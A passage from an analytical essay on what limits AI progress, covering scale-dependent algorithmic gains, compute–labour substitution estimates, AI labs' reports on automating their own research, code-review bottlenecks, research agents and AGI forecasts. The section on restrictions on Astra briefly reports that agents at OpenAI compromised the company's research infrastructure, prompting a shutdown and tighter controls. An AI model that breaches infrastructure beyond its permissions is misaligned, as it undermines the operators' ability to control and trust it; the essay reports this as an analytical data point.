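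A gain of 7.9 is also far below 22,000. Gundlach and his co-authors could not easily test better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, or mixtures of experts, so they added generous estimates for these from other research. The total was still only about 76.

### Gains that grow with scale

Their explanation for the gap is that some innovations save more computation the more of it a developer uses. They trained transformers and LSTMs of various sizes and fitted a curve to each:

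error − 1.9 = k × C^(−α)

C is the computing power used in training, k is a constant, and 1.9 is an estimate of the error that no model could avoid. For LSTMs α was 0.067, and for modern transformers it was 0.093. Each doubling of computing power removed 4.5 per cent of the avoidable error with an LSTM and 6.2 per cent with a transformer. This small difference compounds, so the transformer's advantage was 7.9 times at one level of error and 29 times at a lower one. It would be about 77 times with the computing power typical of 2017.

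Swapping the components hardly changed α. A transformer with the older components had an α of 0.089, so the newer components help by about the same amount at any scale.

Gundlach and his co-authors then extended the curves to the computing power of 2023.

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 | 8.5 |
| Balancing model size and text as Hoffmann's group advised | 3.7 | 1.9 |
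| Everything else they counted | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Total | About 3,360 | 11.7 |

The first two changes account for 88 per cent of the doublings. This also explains why progress seems slower in small models, whose users had the same inventions but gained much less efficiency from the transformer. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the results as efficiency growing by a factor of about 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 at the frontier, though the current version of the paper gives 2.1 for the frontier.

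These are the best numbers supporting the idea that a few relieved limits explain most progress, but they are extrapolated from models with at most 29 million weights to systems that took many thousands of times as much computation. If the difference between the two values of α is up to 25 per cent smaller or larger than measured, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even with the measured small-scale performance held fixed. The two main changes accounted for most of the gains throughout that range. LSTMs might also have done better if people had spent as many years tuning them at large scale as they spent on transformers.

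Calling the transformer a single innovation also helps the bottleneck account, because the comparison with LSTMs credits several separate ideas to one step.

The largest omission is data. Gundlach's group did not test any data sets, and left their uncertain estimate for data out of the 3,360 figure. Ho thinks better data may explain most of the gains that people attribute to algorithms. He cites DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from the outputs of a larger one, BERT, and kept 97 per cent of its abilities with 3 per cent of the training computation. If data improved mainly through thousands of small decisions about what to filter out and what to add, the many-small-gains account would regain much of the plausibility it lost.

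The rarity of large gains also doesn't show that they matter most, because frequent small gains can combine to have as much effect. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that AI companies frequently find improvements of about 1.2 times, sometimes of about 2 times, and once in a while of about 10 times. Thirteen improvements of 1.2 times would together give an improvement of slightly more than 10 times, if they multiply.

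### What scale-dependent gains mean for bottlenecks

Removing a single bottleneck can look like many years of steady invention. If a lab adopts the transformer and then invents nothing else but uses more computing power every year, its efficiency relative to an LSTM keeps growing. In an example from Gundlach et al., a series of such models gains about 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs, but nothing when measured against ordinary transformers.

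The same example shows that computing power and algorithms can be complements. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula:

C = min(A, T) × T

C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training. If A and T are both 10, capability is 100. Raising only A to 100 changes nothing, raising only T to 100 gives 1,000, and raising both gives 10,000. In this example, better algorithms help only if computing power also increases. On this view, the "bitter lesson" that methods which exploit more computing power eventually win is incomplete, because more computing power would have achieved much less with LSTMs.

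Small experiments can also hide a limit. An LSTM's shallower curve matters little in a small experiment and a great deal in a large one, so researchers might not notice the problem until they had the computing power for large experiments. Small tests can likewise understate how useful a new method is. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) gives the hypothetical case of a method that saves half the computation in a small run but 99.9 per cent in a run ten billion times as large. Only tests at several scales would reveal how good it is. Gundlach and his co-authors add that some methods might do worse than the old ones at small scale and better at large scale. More computing power would then reveal both new problems and new solutions, which is close to the bolder version of the bottleneck claim.

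Cunningham and colleagues point out another possible explanation for the pattern. Labs may have found methods that suit large scale because they were scaling up. If computing power stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that make good use of small runs, as university groups already do. A shortage of computing power would then slow progress for a time, but researchers might find a way round it.

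### Can researchers make up for a lack of compute?

Labs use computing power for experiments as well as for training. If researchers can make up for fewer experiments by designing them better, experimental compute is not a strict bottleneck. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between experimental compute and research labor. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

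Their method relies on prices. Wages at these companies rose while the cost of a given amount of computation fell sharply. A company that wants to keep its costs down will respond by buying more computation per researcher, and how much more depends on σ:

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage and r is the price of computation. The estimated elasticity of substitution, σ, was 2.58, which would make researchers and computation good substitutes.

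But a useful experiment in 2024 needed far more computation than one in 2016, because the best models had grown. In their second version, Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced the amount of computation with the number of experiments a lab could run at close to the size of its largest models. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make experiments and researchers almost perfect complements.

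The same facts can put σ above or below 1, depending on whether the input is measured as computation or as experiments. Suppose, as an invented example, that computation becomes 10 times cheaper relative to wages and a lab buys 30 times as much of it per researcher. Measured in computation, σ is about 1.5, because the quantity rose by a larger factor than the price fell. Now suppose that a frontier experiment takes 100 times as much computation as before. Each experiment then costs 10 times as much relative to wages, and the lab can run only 0.3 times as many per researcher. The number of experiments fell by a smaller factor than their price rose, so σ is about 0.5.

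The answer depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Whitfill and Wu give one reason to favour the second version. Adding the size of the largest models to the calculation changed the estimate, which should not have happened if the first version were right. Gundlach's results suggest that some of the best methods show their advantage only at large scale, which would also favour the second.

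The data are poor, however. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much computation each lab used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the lab used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption could distort both estimates if the true ratio changed over time. The second estimate is especially sensitive to such changes, because a fixed ratio implies that the number of frontier experiments never changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which final training runs took only 10 per cent of the computing power for research and development. The first estimate also fell to 0.89, just inside the range for complements, when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computation differently.

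Even if the inputs are complements, it matters how strongly. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a σ of about 0.83, at which an unlimited supply of extremely able AI researchers would speed up software progress about 30 times with today's chips. If σ were zero, they would not speed it up at all unless experiments had been plentiful to begin with.

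A lab could get a better answer by randomly assigning computing power to its teams and comparing their results. As a much cheaper method, Cunningham and colleagues also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

### The returns to research effort

If AI systems take over research, whether each improvement brings a larger one depends partly on the returns to research effort, meaning how fast efficiency grows relative to the effort that goes into it. With a return of 1.5, doubling the effort eventually raises efficiency by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8. If AI did all the research and the amount it could do grew in line with its efficiency, any return above 1 would make progress accelerate.

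Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, find a substantial chance that the returns are above 1, but the estimates are so uncertain that the returns could also be below 1. Research also needs computing power for experiments. If doubling computing power alone raises research effort by a factor of 2^(2/3), then doubling the AI researchers alone raises it by only 2^(1/3). This divides the returns by about three, which puts them below 1 on Ho and Whitfill's figures. The calculation assumes a σ of exactly 1, so computing power can stop the acceleration without being indispensable.

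Cunningham and colleagues estimate the whole feedback loop. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one scale. Progress would speed up without extra people or chips if

(returns to research) × (rise in research productivity per index point) × (index points per unit of efficiency) > 1

They put the first term at 1, because research inputs and efficiency both seem to triple each year. The third term is about 6.5, counting each increase in efficiency by a factor of e (about 2.7) as one unit. The second term therefore has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent per point.

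The actual productivity gain per point seems to be about 9 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little measurable help. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported being 4 times as productive with AI, and 16 successive gains of 9 per cent compound to about 4 times. Gains of 15 per cent per point would have made them more than 9 times as productive.

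This comparison is very rough. The engineers judged their own productivity, which Cunningham and colleagues think they very probably overestimated, and they were describing another model, Claude Mythos Preview. But 9 per cent is an average over the whole period, and each point may now be worth more than it was at the start. The calculation also does not show whether chips, people or data are the bottleneck.

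Cunningham and colleagues also describe a METR experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, while spending on human researchers kept producing gains. This looks like one of the growth spurts described earlier, though the agents' results came from a single run.

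### Is progress too smooth for bottlenecks?

Epoch's index has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. A critic could say that if progress came from one bottleneck after another, the index would stay flat while researchers were stuck and jump when they succeeded.

The line doesn't have to look like that if each solution produces its gains gradually. A new method often brings small gains while people learn to use it, then large ones, then small ones again as its possibilities run out. Its total contribution over time forms an S-curve. In this invented example, a new method arrives every two years, and the table lists how many points each method adds each year. Method A arrived two years before the table starts.

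| Year | A | B | C | D | Total gain | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | – | – | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 4 | 10 | – | – | 14 | 29 |
| 3 | 0 | 11 | 3 | – | 14 | 43 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 10 | – | 14 | 57 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 72 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 9 | 14 | 86 |

The index rises in almost a straight line, even though methods A and B stop producing gains and C slows down. This depends on when C arrives. If C had arrived two years later, the yearly gains would have been 15, 14, 11, 4, 8 and 19, and the blockage in year 4 would have been obvious.

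Some people who follow AI describe its recent history this way. A reader commenting on Epoch AI's newsletter recalls that whenever a slowdown seemed likely in the past five years, a new "mini-paradigm" appeared: first pretraining, then human preference data, then reinforcement learning environments, then longer reasoning. The reader thinks many of these are now approaching diminishing returns. This is one person's impression, formed in hindsight, and nobody has measured the returns from each mini-paradigm separately.

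Steady growth in the inputs would also produce a straight line. Cunningham and colleagues report that training compute has grown by a factor of 4 to 5 each year. At their figure of 6.5 points per unit, that growth and a yearly tripling of efficiency would add 16 to 18 points a year, slightly more than the index has gained. Steady growth could therefore explain the trend without a succession of bottlenecks. But Ho observed in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, so this explanation may fit recent progress less well.

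A smooth index rules out a strict version of the bottleneck account, in which nearly all measured progress stops for a year or more until researchers remove one obstacle. It does not rule out bottlenecks that overlap or last only a few months, or a long blockage in one ability. Gains on other tests can hide such a blockage, and the tests may not cover that ability at all. To distinguish staggered bottlenecks from many small gains, researchers would need a separate record for each method, showing whether its gains shrank as the next method's gains began.

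## Reports from inside AI companies

Historians and statisticians look for bottlenecks when they already know which solutions worked. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI described how AI was changing their own research as it happened, so hindsight was less likely to distort which bottlenecks they identified. But both companies sell the systems they describe, and both chose which figures to publish. The figures are all self-reported, and they come from logs of code and computer use, from AI systems used as judges, and from employees' estimates of their own productivity, which are the weakest evidence.

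Most of this evidence concerns workflow limits, the stages where work piles up because people or machines cannot keep pace. A scientific limit, by contrast, is something nobody yet knows how to make AI systems do, however quickly the work moves.

### Code review at Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase in May. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic launched Claude Code, a tool that lets the model write and run code. The amount of code engineers merged per day stayed constant from 2021 to 2024, but by the second quarter of 2026 it was 8 times the 2024 level.

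Programmers normally review each other's code before it becomes part of a product. Anthropic says that human review "has become a new bottleneck" as engineers produce more code, and it cites Amdahl's law as the reason. It gives no figures for waiting times. In the terms used here, review is a known limit, because software companies reviewed code long before AI could write it. Anthropic also has more new ideas and tools than it can pursue. It reports a similar shift in cybersecurity, where Claude has found over ten thousand serious vulnerabilities and fixing them is now the slow step.

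Anthropic is already trying to relieve the limit on review with an automated Claude reviewer, which now reads every proposed change. When the company tested it on old code, the reviewer caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the claude.ai website, all of which engineers had missed.

Anthropic admits that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. In March 2026 the company polled 130 employees on its research teams. The median estimate was that they produced 4 times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. Cunningham and colleagues used the fourfold estimate in their rough calculation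 of the feedback loop.

The poll left out work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors to a thousandth of its former rate. The engineer in charge guessed that the work would have taken a person four years. But if Anthropic would never have paid an engineer to spend four years on those errors, the fixes were worth less to it than that time.

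### Choosing the next step in research

Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose what to do next in an investigation, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had followed an unhelpful direction. Claude saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the proposal or the researcher's choice was better. It preferred the proposal in 51 per cent of cases for the best model of November 2025, and in 64 per cent for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

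Anthropic picked these moments because the researchers had chosen badly, so the result does not show that Claude now has better judgement than the researchers. On another 127 moments, where the researcher's next move was strong, the judge preferred the models' proposals only about 20 per cent of the time.

Both samples are necessary because the judge knew how the researcher's choice had worked out. This knowledge probably counted against the researcher in the first sample and in the researcher's favour in the second. The second sample also shows that the judge did not simply prefer whatever a model had written. If every moment resembled one sample or the other, Claude would beat the researchers overall only if more than two-thirds of their choices were weak:

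0.64 × 0.68 + 0.20 × 0.32 ≈ 0.50

The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is more informative than either number alone because both models faced the same moments. It suggests that Claude got better at noticing wrong turns. But with only 129 moments, each percentage is uncertain by about plus or minus 8 points, and nobody tested whether Claude's proposals worked.

In September, Anthropic added that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). This figure is also self-reported, and it measures how much work the company delegates, which could rise without research getting faster.

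### Agents at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives more detail on how researchers spend their time and computing power. By mid-August, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is 8 hours of an agent's running time, so this is roughly one agent working around the clock for each person. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked. The figure measures running time rather than results, so it includes hours agents spend on useless ideas.

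Agents still needed a lot of human help. OpenAI used an AI classifier to sort tasks by how long they would take a person and to judge whether the agent had succeeded. Over six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person 4 to 8 hours. If each intervention takes a researcher's attention, a lab cannot multiply its output just by starting more agents.

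OpenAI expects that the hardest tasks to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort and "become the important bottlenecks to future progress". The growing share follows from Amdahl's law, as in the 100-hour project, where experiments took up most of the time once coding was 8 times faster.

Those tasks may stop being bottlenecks if agents learn to do them. OpenAI reports that its researchers now delegate more of every type of work to agents than in January, including technical help and monitoring training runs. High-level planning is still a tiny fraction of the text that agents produce. This is only weak evidence that agents cannot plan, because a decision that changes a whole project may take only a sentence to write.

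The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached its highest level in August 2026, in records that go back to January 2025. OpenAI notes that its computing power also grew a lot over this period, so the increase may be due to agents, more chips or both. It also doesn't report the size of the experiments. A lab can run many more small experiments while running fewer large ones, as the dispute over Whitfill and Wu's two estimates showed.

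Waiting for technical help seems to have become less of a bottleneck at OpenAI. Researchers used to ask other teams for help when their experiments failed for technical reasons, and some teams held regular office hours for this. Attendance has fallen, one team has stopped its sessions, and researchers post fewer requests in one of the main support channels. OpenAI knows of no other human support channel that has taken over the requests. Researchers who no longer wait for a colleague to fix their experiment can start the next one sooner, though OpenAI has not measured how much time this saves.

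### The restrictions on Astra

Events at OpenAI in July and August 2026 provided a natural experiment on computing power. On 20 July, the company temporarily shut down its training service after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it restored the service with tighter restrictions. On 7 August, preliminary evidence suggested that its model Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, so the company required researchers to run Astra in more secure environments. OpenAI made both changes for security reasons, not because research on Astra had become less promising.

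In the week after 7 August, the number of GPUs allocated to reinforcement learning with Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 per cent. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which offset about 85 per cent of the decline. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the combined allocation, and that the combined allocation fell by about 2 per cent.

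Researchers therefore had other uses ready for most of the computing power, as expected if a lab works on many problems at once. A strict bottleneck in Astra research would have left the chips idle or forced the company to wait. OpenAI also heard from researchers who had found new uses for chips the restrictions freed.

But the experiment measures an input to research, and OpenAI did not report whether the replacement work was as valuable. Researchers had presumably ranked it lower, or they would have given it the chips already. The comparison also covers only a single week. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the computing power for Astra had gone to tests of the new safety and security measures, so some of the later fall may have occurred because those tests were finished. Since total computing power hardly changed, the episode also cannot show what would happen if a lab had less of it.

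### Ordinary software work

Independent researchers have measured AI's effect on programmers outside the AI labs more carefully. Hao He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged within a year. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to the shared code. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

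Active developers wrote an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Other changes at the company may explain part of this increase. Hao He's group therefore compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, relative to colleagues in the same month whose AI use had not changed. By this estimate, AI raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level. The size of the effect remains uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

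They also checked whether developers had met the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests. This seems unlikely, because the median pull request had grown from 35 lines to 61.

Across the whole company, the number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to deal with. The company responded mainly by automating review:

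| Share of pull requests with | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89 | 68 |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39 | 21 |
| An automated review | 19 | 84 |

For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were later 310. About 65 of those had a human comment, up from 39, which is only a slight increase per reviewer. The other 245 or so had no human comment, up from 61. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled.

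This looks like a real bottleneck in careful human review, but output kept growing because the company stopped requiring such review for much of its code. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. However, reversals would not reveal code that works today but will be hard to maintain in two years. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20 per cent longer from first human review to merging than comparable ones, though the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as complexity.

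Automating code review may not be enough to help developers keep up with the number of pull requests. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and surveyed 2,590. Those who used AI for review did not report less difficulty keeping up than those who didn't. This is only a correlation, and overloaded reviewers may be the most likely to try AI.

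Of those who answered a question about their role, 71 per cent agreed that their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns, such as design and the purpose of a change. AI has partly created this work, because programmers can try out a design so quickly that they discuss designs less in advance, and reviewers may first see a design after the code is written.

### From code to released software

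Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked the gains through to the point where software reaches users in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a working paper released in May that has not been peer reviewed. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, so that hidden AI use was less likely to affect the comparison. Coding activity, measured in commits (saved sets of changes), rose by 40 per cent with autocomplete, by 140 per cent once developers also used interactive agents, and by 180 per cent once they added autonomous agents.

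| Output | Multiple of the level without AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A 180 per cent increase in commits led to only a 30 per cent increase in releases. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, a September summary from MIT Sloan, that the release figure includes no effect from autonomous agents because they cannot release software directly.

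Demirer and his co-authors attribute the drop between stages to human work at the later stages, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next. At this elasticity, with two equally weighted inputs, doubling one input raises output by 21 per cent, and an unlimited supply of it raises output by 26 per cent. They calculated the elasticity from the drop itself, so it is not separate evidence of what caused the drop.

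The largest drop comes between lines of code and commits, before a pull request reaches a reviewer. AI may write longer code for the same change, which is another reason to discount Anthropic's eightfold figure, since it counts lines. Later in the process, the limit may lie outside software production. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the extra apps were poor or whether users take time to find and adopt them.

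These three studies show that faster coding shifts work to later stages, but none of them is about AI research, and the size of the shift at a software company is a poor guide to its size at an AI lab. A business customer usually wants software that does something specific, and a reviewer can check whether it does. In research, much of the code serves one experiment and may never reach a product, so review may matter less. But an unnoticed error can lead a lab to abandon a good idea.

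### Agents with unpublished research questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) more directly tested whether agents can do research. They gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other concerned how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training examples. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, and GPUs for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

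The agents did all the engineering without human help, apart from one fault in the software that ran them. They repaired crashed GPU servers, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote two complete papers. The graders rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent tried a few signals from inside the model it was studying, found nothing useful, and concluded that no such signal would work, which the grader called a "huge leap".

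More resources would probably not have helped. Both agents left over half their credit unspent, and an extra 24 hours, included in the six days, did not fix the papers. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults the human graders later found, but the agents added caveats instead of changing direction.

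Kirgis and his co-authors suggest that if AI reviewers can recognise good research, developers could use their verdicts to train better research agents. But they note that both papers reviewed were bad, so the reviewers may have been rejecting everything.

Before the experiment, the team surveyed twelve of its collaborators. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix, but this did not happen. Most expected the papers to fail because the agents lacked creativity or judgement, and they seem to have been right. Poor judgement was therefore a known limit, and it became easier to see once engineering problems no longer stopped the agents.

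Anthropic reported that a group of Claude agents did much better than two researchers in an experiment on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. In a week, the researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97 per cent, using about $18,000 of computing power. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the score to improve. The agents' method also didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

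The two results are compatible if agents are good at raising a fixed score and bad at deciding what would count as an answer. But Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, and the graders knew that AI had written the results. A further run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions failed in similar ways. Kirgis and colleagues also say they do not know how much frontier AI development depends on open-ended research of this kind.

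### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR published the most detailed outside assessment on 5 November 2026, after an 11-week investigation with access to Anthropic's internal data and staff. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and attributed most of it to AI.

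Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. If this were accurate, most of the gain in individual work would not have carried over into better models, as we would expect from the studies of software. But the figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and it compares work with AI to work without any, whereas the 1.9 figure compares the past year with a period when staff already used AI.

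METR found no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It added that its view had changed several times and that it was "not confident" in its current assessment. Even if METR is right, one of these inputs could still slow progress. METR's list also leaves out human judgement and review. According to a statement by Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR also concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

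Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and McCandlish said that the company had decided not to reveal exactly what was driving the speed-up. Without that information, readers cannot tell whether Anthropic had removed one bottleneck or made many small improvements.

### From workflow limits to scientific limits

Companies can relieve a workflow limit by hiring reviewers, automating part of the checking or accepting code that no human has read. Researchers would still have to work out how to build a model that can do something no model has done before. Anthropic acknowledges that more computing power and data may not produce the judgement of a great researcher, in which case progress would need a new idea. The move from writing code to reviewing it is therefore good evidence that relieving one stage of a process makes another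 more important, but weak evidence that scientific limits follow one another in the same way or that researchers can overcome them.

A faster workflow might still expose scientific limits sooner. Anthropic describes most progress between major discoveries as incremental: "we scale something up, see what breaks, fix it, and try again". If so, a lab that completes this cycle twice as fast should also find new problems twice as fast, at least until it runs short of chips. But the crashes and bugs that Anthropic describes in detail are engineering faults, and neither company reports that removing a workflow limit exposed a new scientific problem.

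A lab could test the connection without revealing its methods to competitors. Before automating a stage of research or lifting a restriction, it could give an outside evaluator a list of the scientific problems it expected to meet. The evaluator could later compare the list with the problems researchers actually met, and check whether model scores had improved faster.

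## Forecasts based on missing capabilities and scarce inputs

People who name the next bottleneck often want to predict when AI will match humans at nearly all intellectual work, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). Some think AGI is far off because AI systems still lack important abilities, while others look at the same gaps and think it is close because so few remain. Several of their lists of missing abilities are now old enough to check.

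### Problems that grow as people solve them

In *The AI Progress Paradox*, the software entrepreneur Steve Newman (2023) expected AGI to take decades, even though AI systems were passing one exam after another. He argued that people discover the full extent of some problems only as they solve parts of them, so their estimate of the total work grows as they make progress. For example, researchers realised that cancer is many diseases after drugs that killed cancer cells in one patient failed in another.

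Newman saw the same pattern in AI. Chess programs learned to play well without being able to do much else, although people had assumed that a machine would have to master thinking first. He thought GPT-4's success on a biology exam was similar, because the model seemed to combine shallow reasoning with an enormous store of facts. The tests that AI systems were passing also required no background knowledge of a particular workplace, and a qualified person could do each part in a few minutes without going back to revise anything.

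How long this delays the finish depends on how much new work each solution reveals. Suppose a team thinks a project consists of 100 tasks, but every 10 tasks it completes reveal 6 more. The true total is

100 / (1 − 0.6) = 250 tasks

If every 10 completed tasks revealed another 10, the team would never get closer to finishing. The delay also depends on the team's speed. At a steady 20 tasks a year, the project takes 12.5 years instead of the expected 5. If the team starts at that pace and doubles it every year, the project takes 3.7 years instead of 2.5. Newman's argument is therefore a good reason to lengthen an estimate somewhat, but it supports a forecast of decades only if research doesn't speed up much or if each solution reveals nearly as much work as it completes. A forecaster who knows that estimates tend to grow can also allow for this in advance.

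### Driverless cars

Newman's main example is driving. In 2007, autonomous cars did well in the Urban Challenge, a competition held by DARPA, the American defence research agency, and companies then spent billions of dollars developing them. By 2023, cars from Waymo and Cruise had driven millions of miles with nobody at the wheel, yet Newman judged them not ready for general use. He argued that engineers have to encounter the difficulties in order. A car that can't stay in its lane can't go out on the roads, where it would come across windblown rubbish. Until it can deal with rubbish, it can't cover enough miles to come across many emergency crews.

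The number of miles driven matters because some situations are rare. If a situation arises once in a million miles on average, a fleet has about a 1 per cent chance of encountering it in 10,000 miles and a 63 per cent chance in a million miles.

Only some of Newman's examples are hidden limits. He mentions a Cruise car that drove into a construction area and stopped in wet concrete. Everyone knew cars would meet construction work, so this was a known limit in a form few would have imagined. People also began putting traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless cars to confuse them, and Newman knew of nobody who had predicted it. That was a created problem, since nobody had a reason to do it before there were driverless cars.

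Driverless taxis have since become an ordinary service in some cities. Waymo provided about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and more than 500,000 in 2026, when it operated in 15 markets, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, its busiest month there. The cars had no passenger for nearly half of their miles, which limits Waymo's income but not the cars' ability to drive.

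On 11 November, however, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Three of its cars had entered an active construction closure, and another had tried to pass police who were holding back traffic, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June because of similar mistakes, so its first corrections had not been enough. It had also suspended service in Georgia and Texas after cars drove into flooded streets, and recalled about 3,000 cars that might not stop for school buses.

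Waymo stopped freeway rides in every market after the November order, Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Its cars kept running on other streets, and the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that their crash rate per million miles was falling.

Newman was right that awkward situations would keep causing trouble despite great progress. But construction was already on his list of difficulties in 2023, so the freeway ban is better evidence that known limits can persist than that progress reveals hidden ones. Waymo's cars also became useful before it had solved every problem on the list, because it could keep them away from freeways and floods. Driverless cars can now provide a taxi service within a city, but they still can't go everywhere a human driver can.

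### A single weakness can hide how close a system is

A missing ability can also be a reason to forecast faster progress. A system that is good at nearly everything a job requires, but fails because of one weakness, will look much further from success than it is. Mollick makes this argument about reverse salients, and *Are we in a continual learning overhang?* applies it to continual learning, the ability to learn permanently from experience, which today's models lack. If recent continual learning methods work at scale, and no other major obstacle appears, AGI may be closer than most people expect.

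The second condition is the difficult one. Suppose a system must get ten abilities right to complete a job. It succeeds 99 per cent of the time at nine of them but only 10 per cent of the time at the tenth, so it completes the job 9 per cent of the time. If developers raise the tenth to 99 per cent, it completes the job 90 per cent of the time. But suppose three of the other nine abilities worked only 50 per cent of the time. The same improvement to the tenth would then raise the success rate from 1 per cent to 12 per cent. Both systems improve about tenfold, but only the first becomes reliable enough to be useful.

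Both systems nearly always fail before the fix, so a developer can learn little from completed jobs about which one they have. A better test would be to have a person supply the missing ability. For example, someone could write down what a model should remember from each day's work and give it the notes the next morning. If the model then did the job well, memory was probably the main obstacle.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel combines the two conclusions in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, where he is "moderately bearish" about the short term and "explosively bullish" about the long term. He notes that AI companies pay for special training environments that teach models to use a web browser or Excel, which would be pointless if models were about to learn such things on the job.

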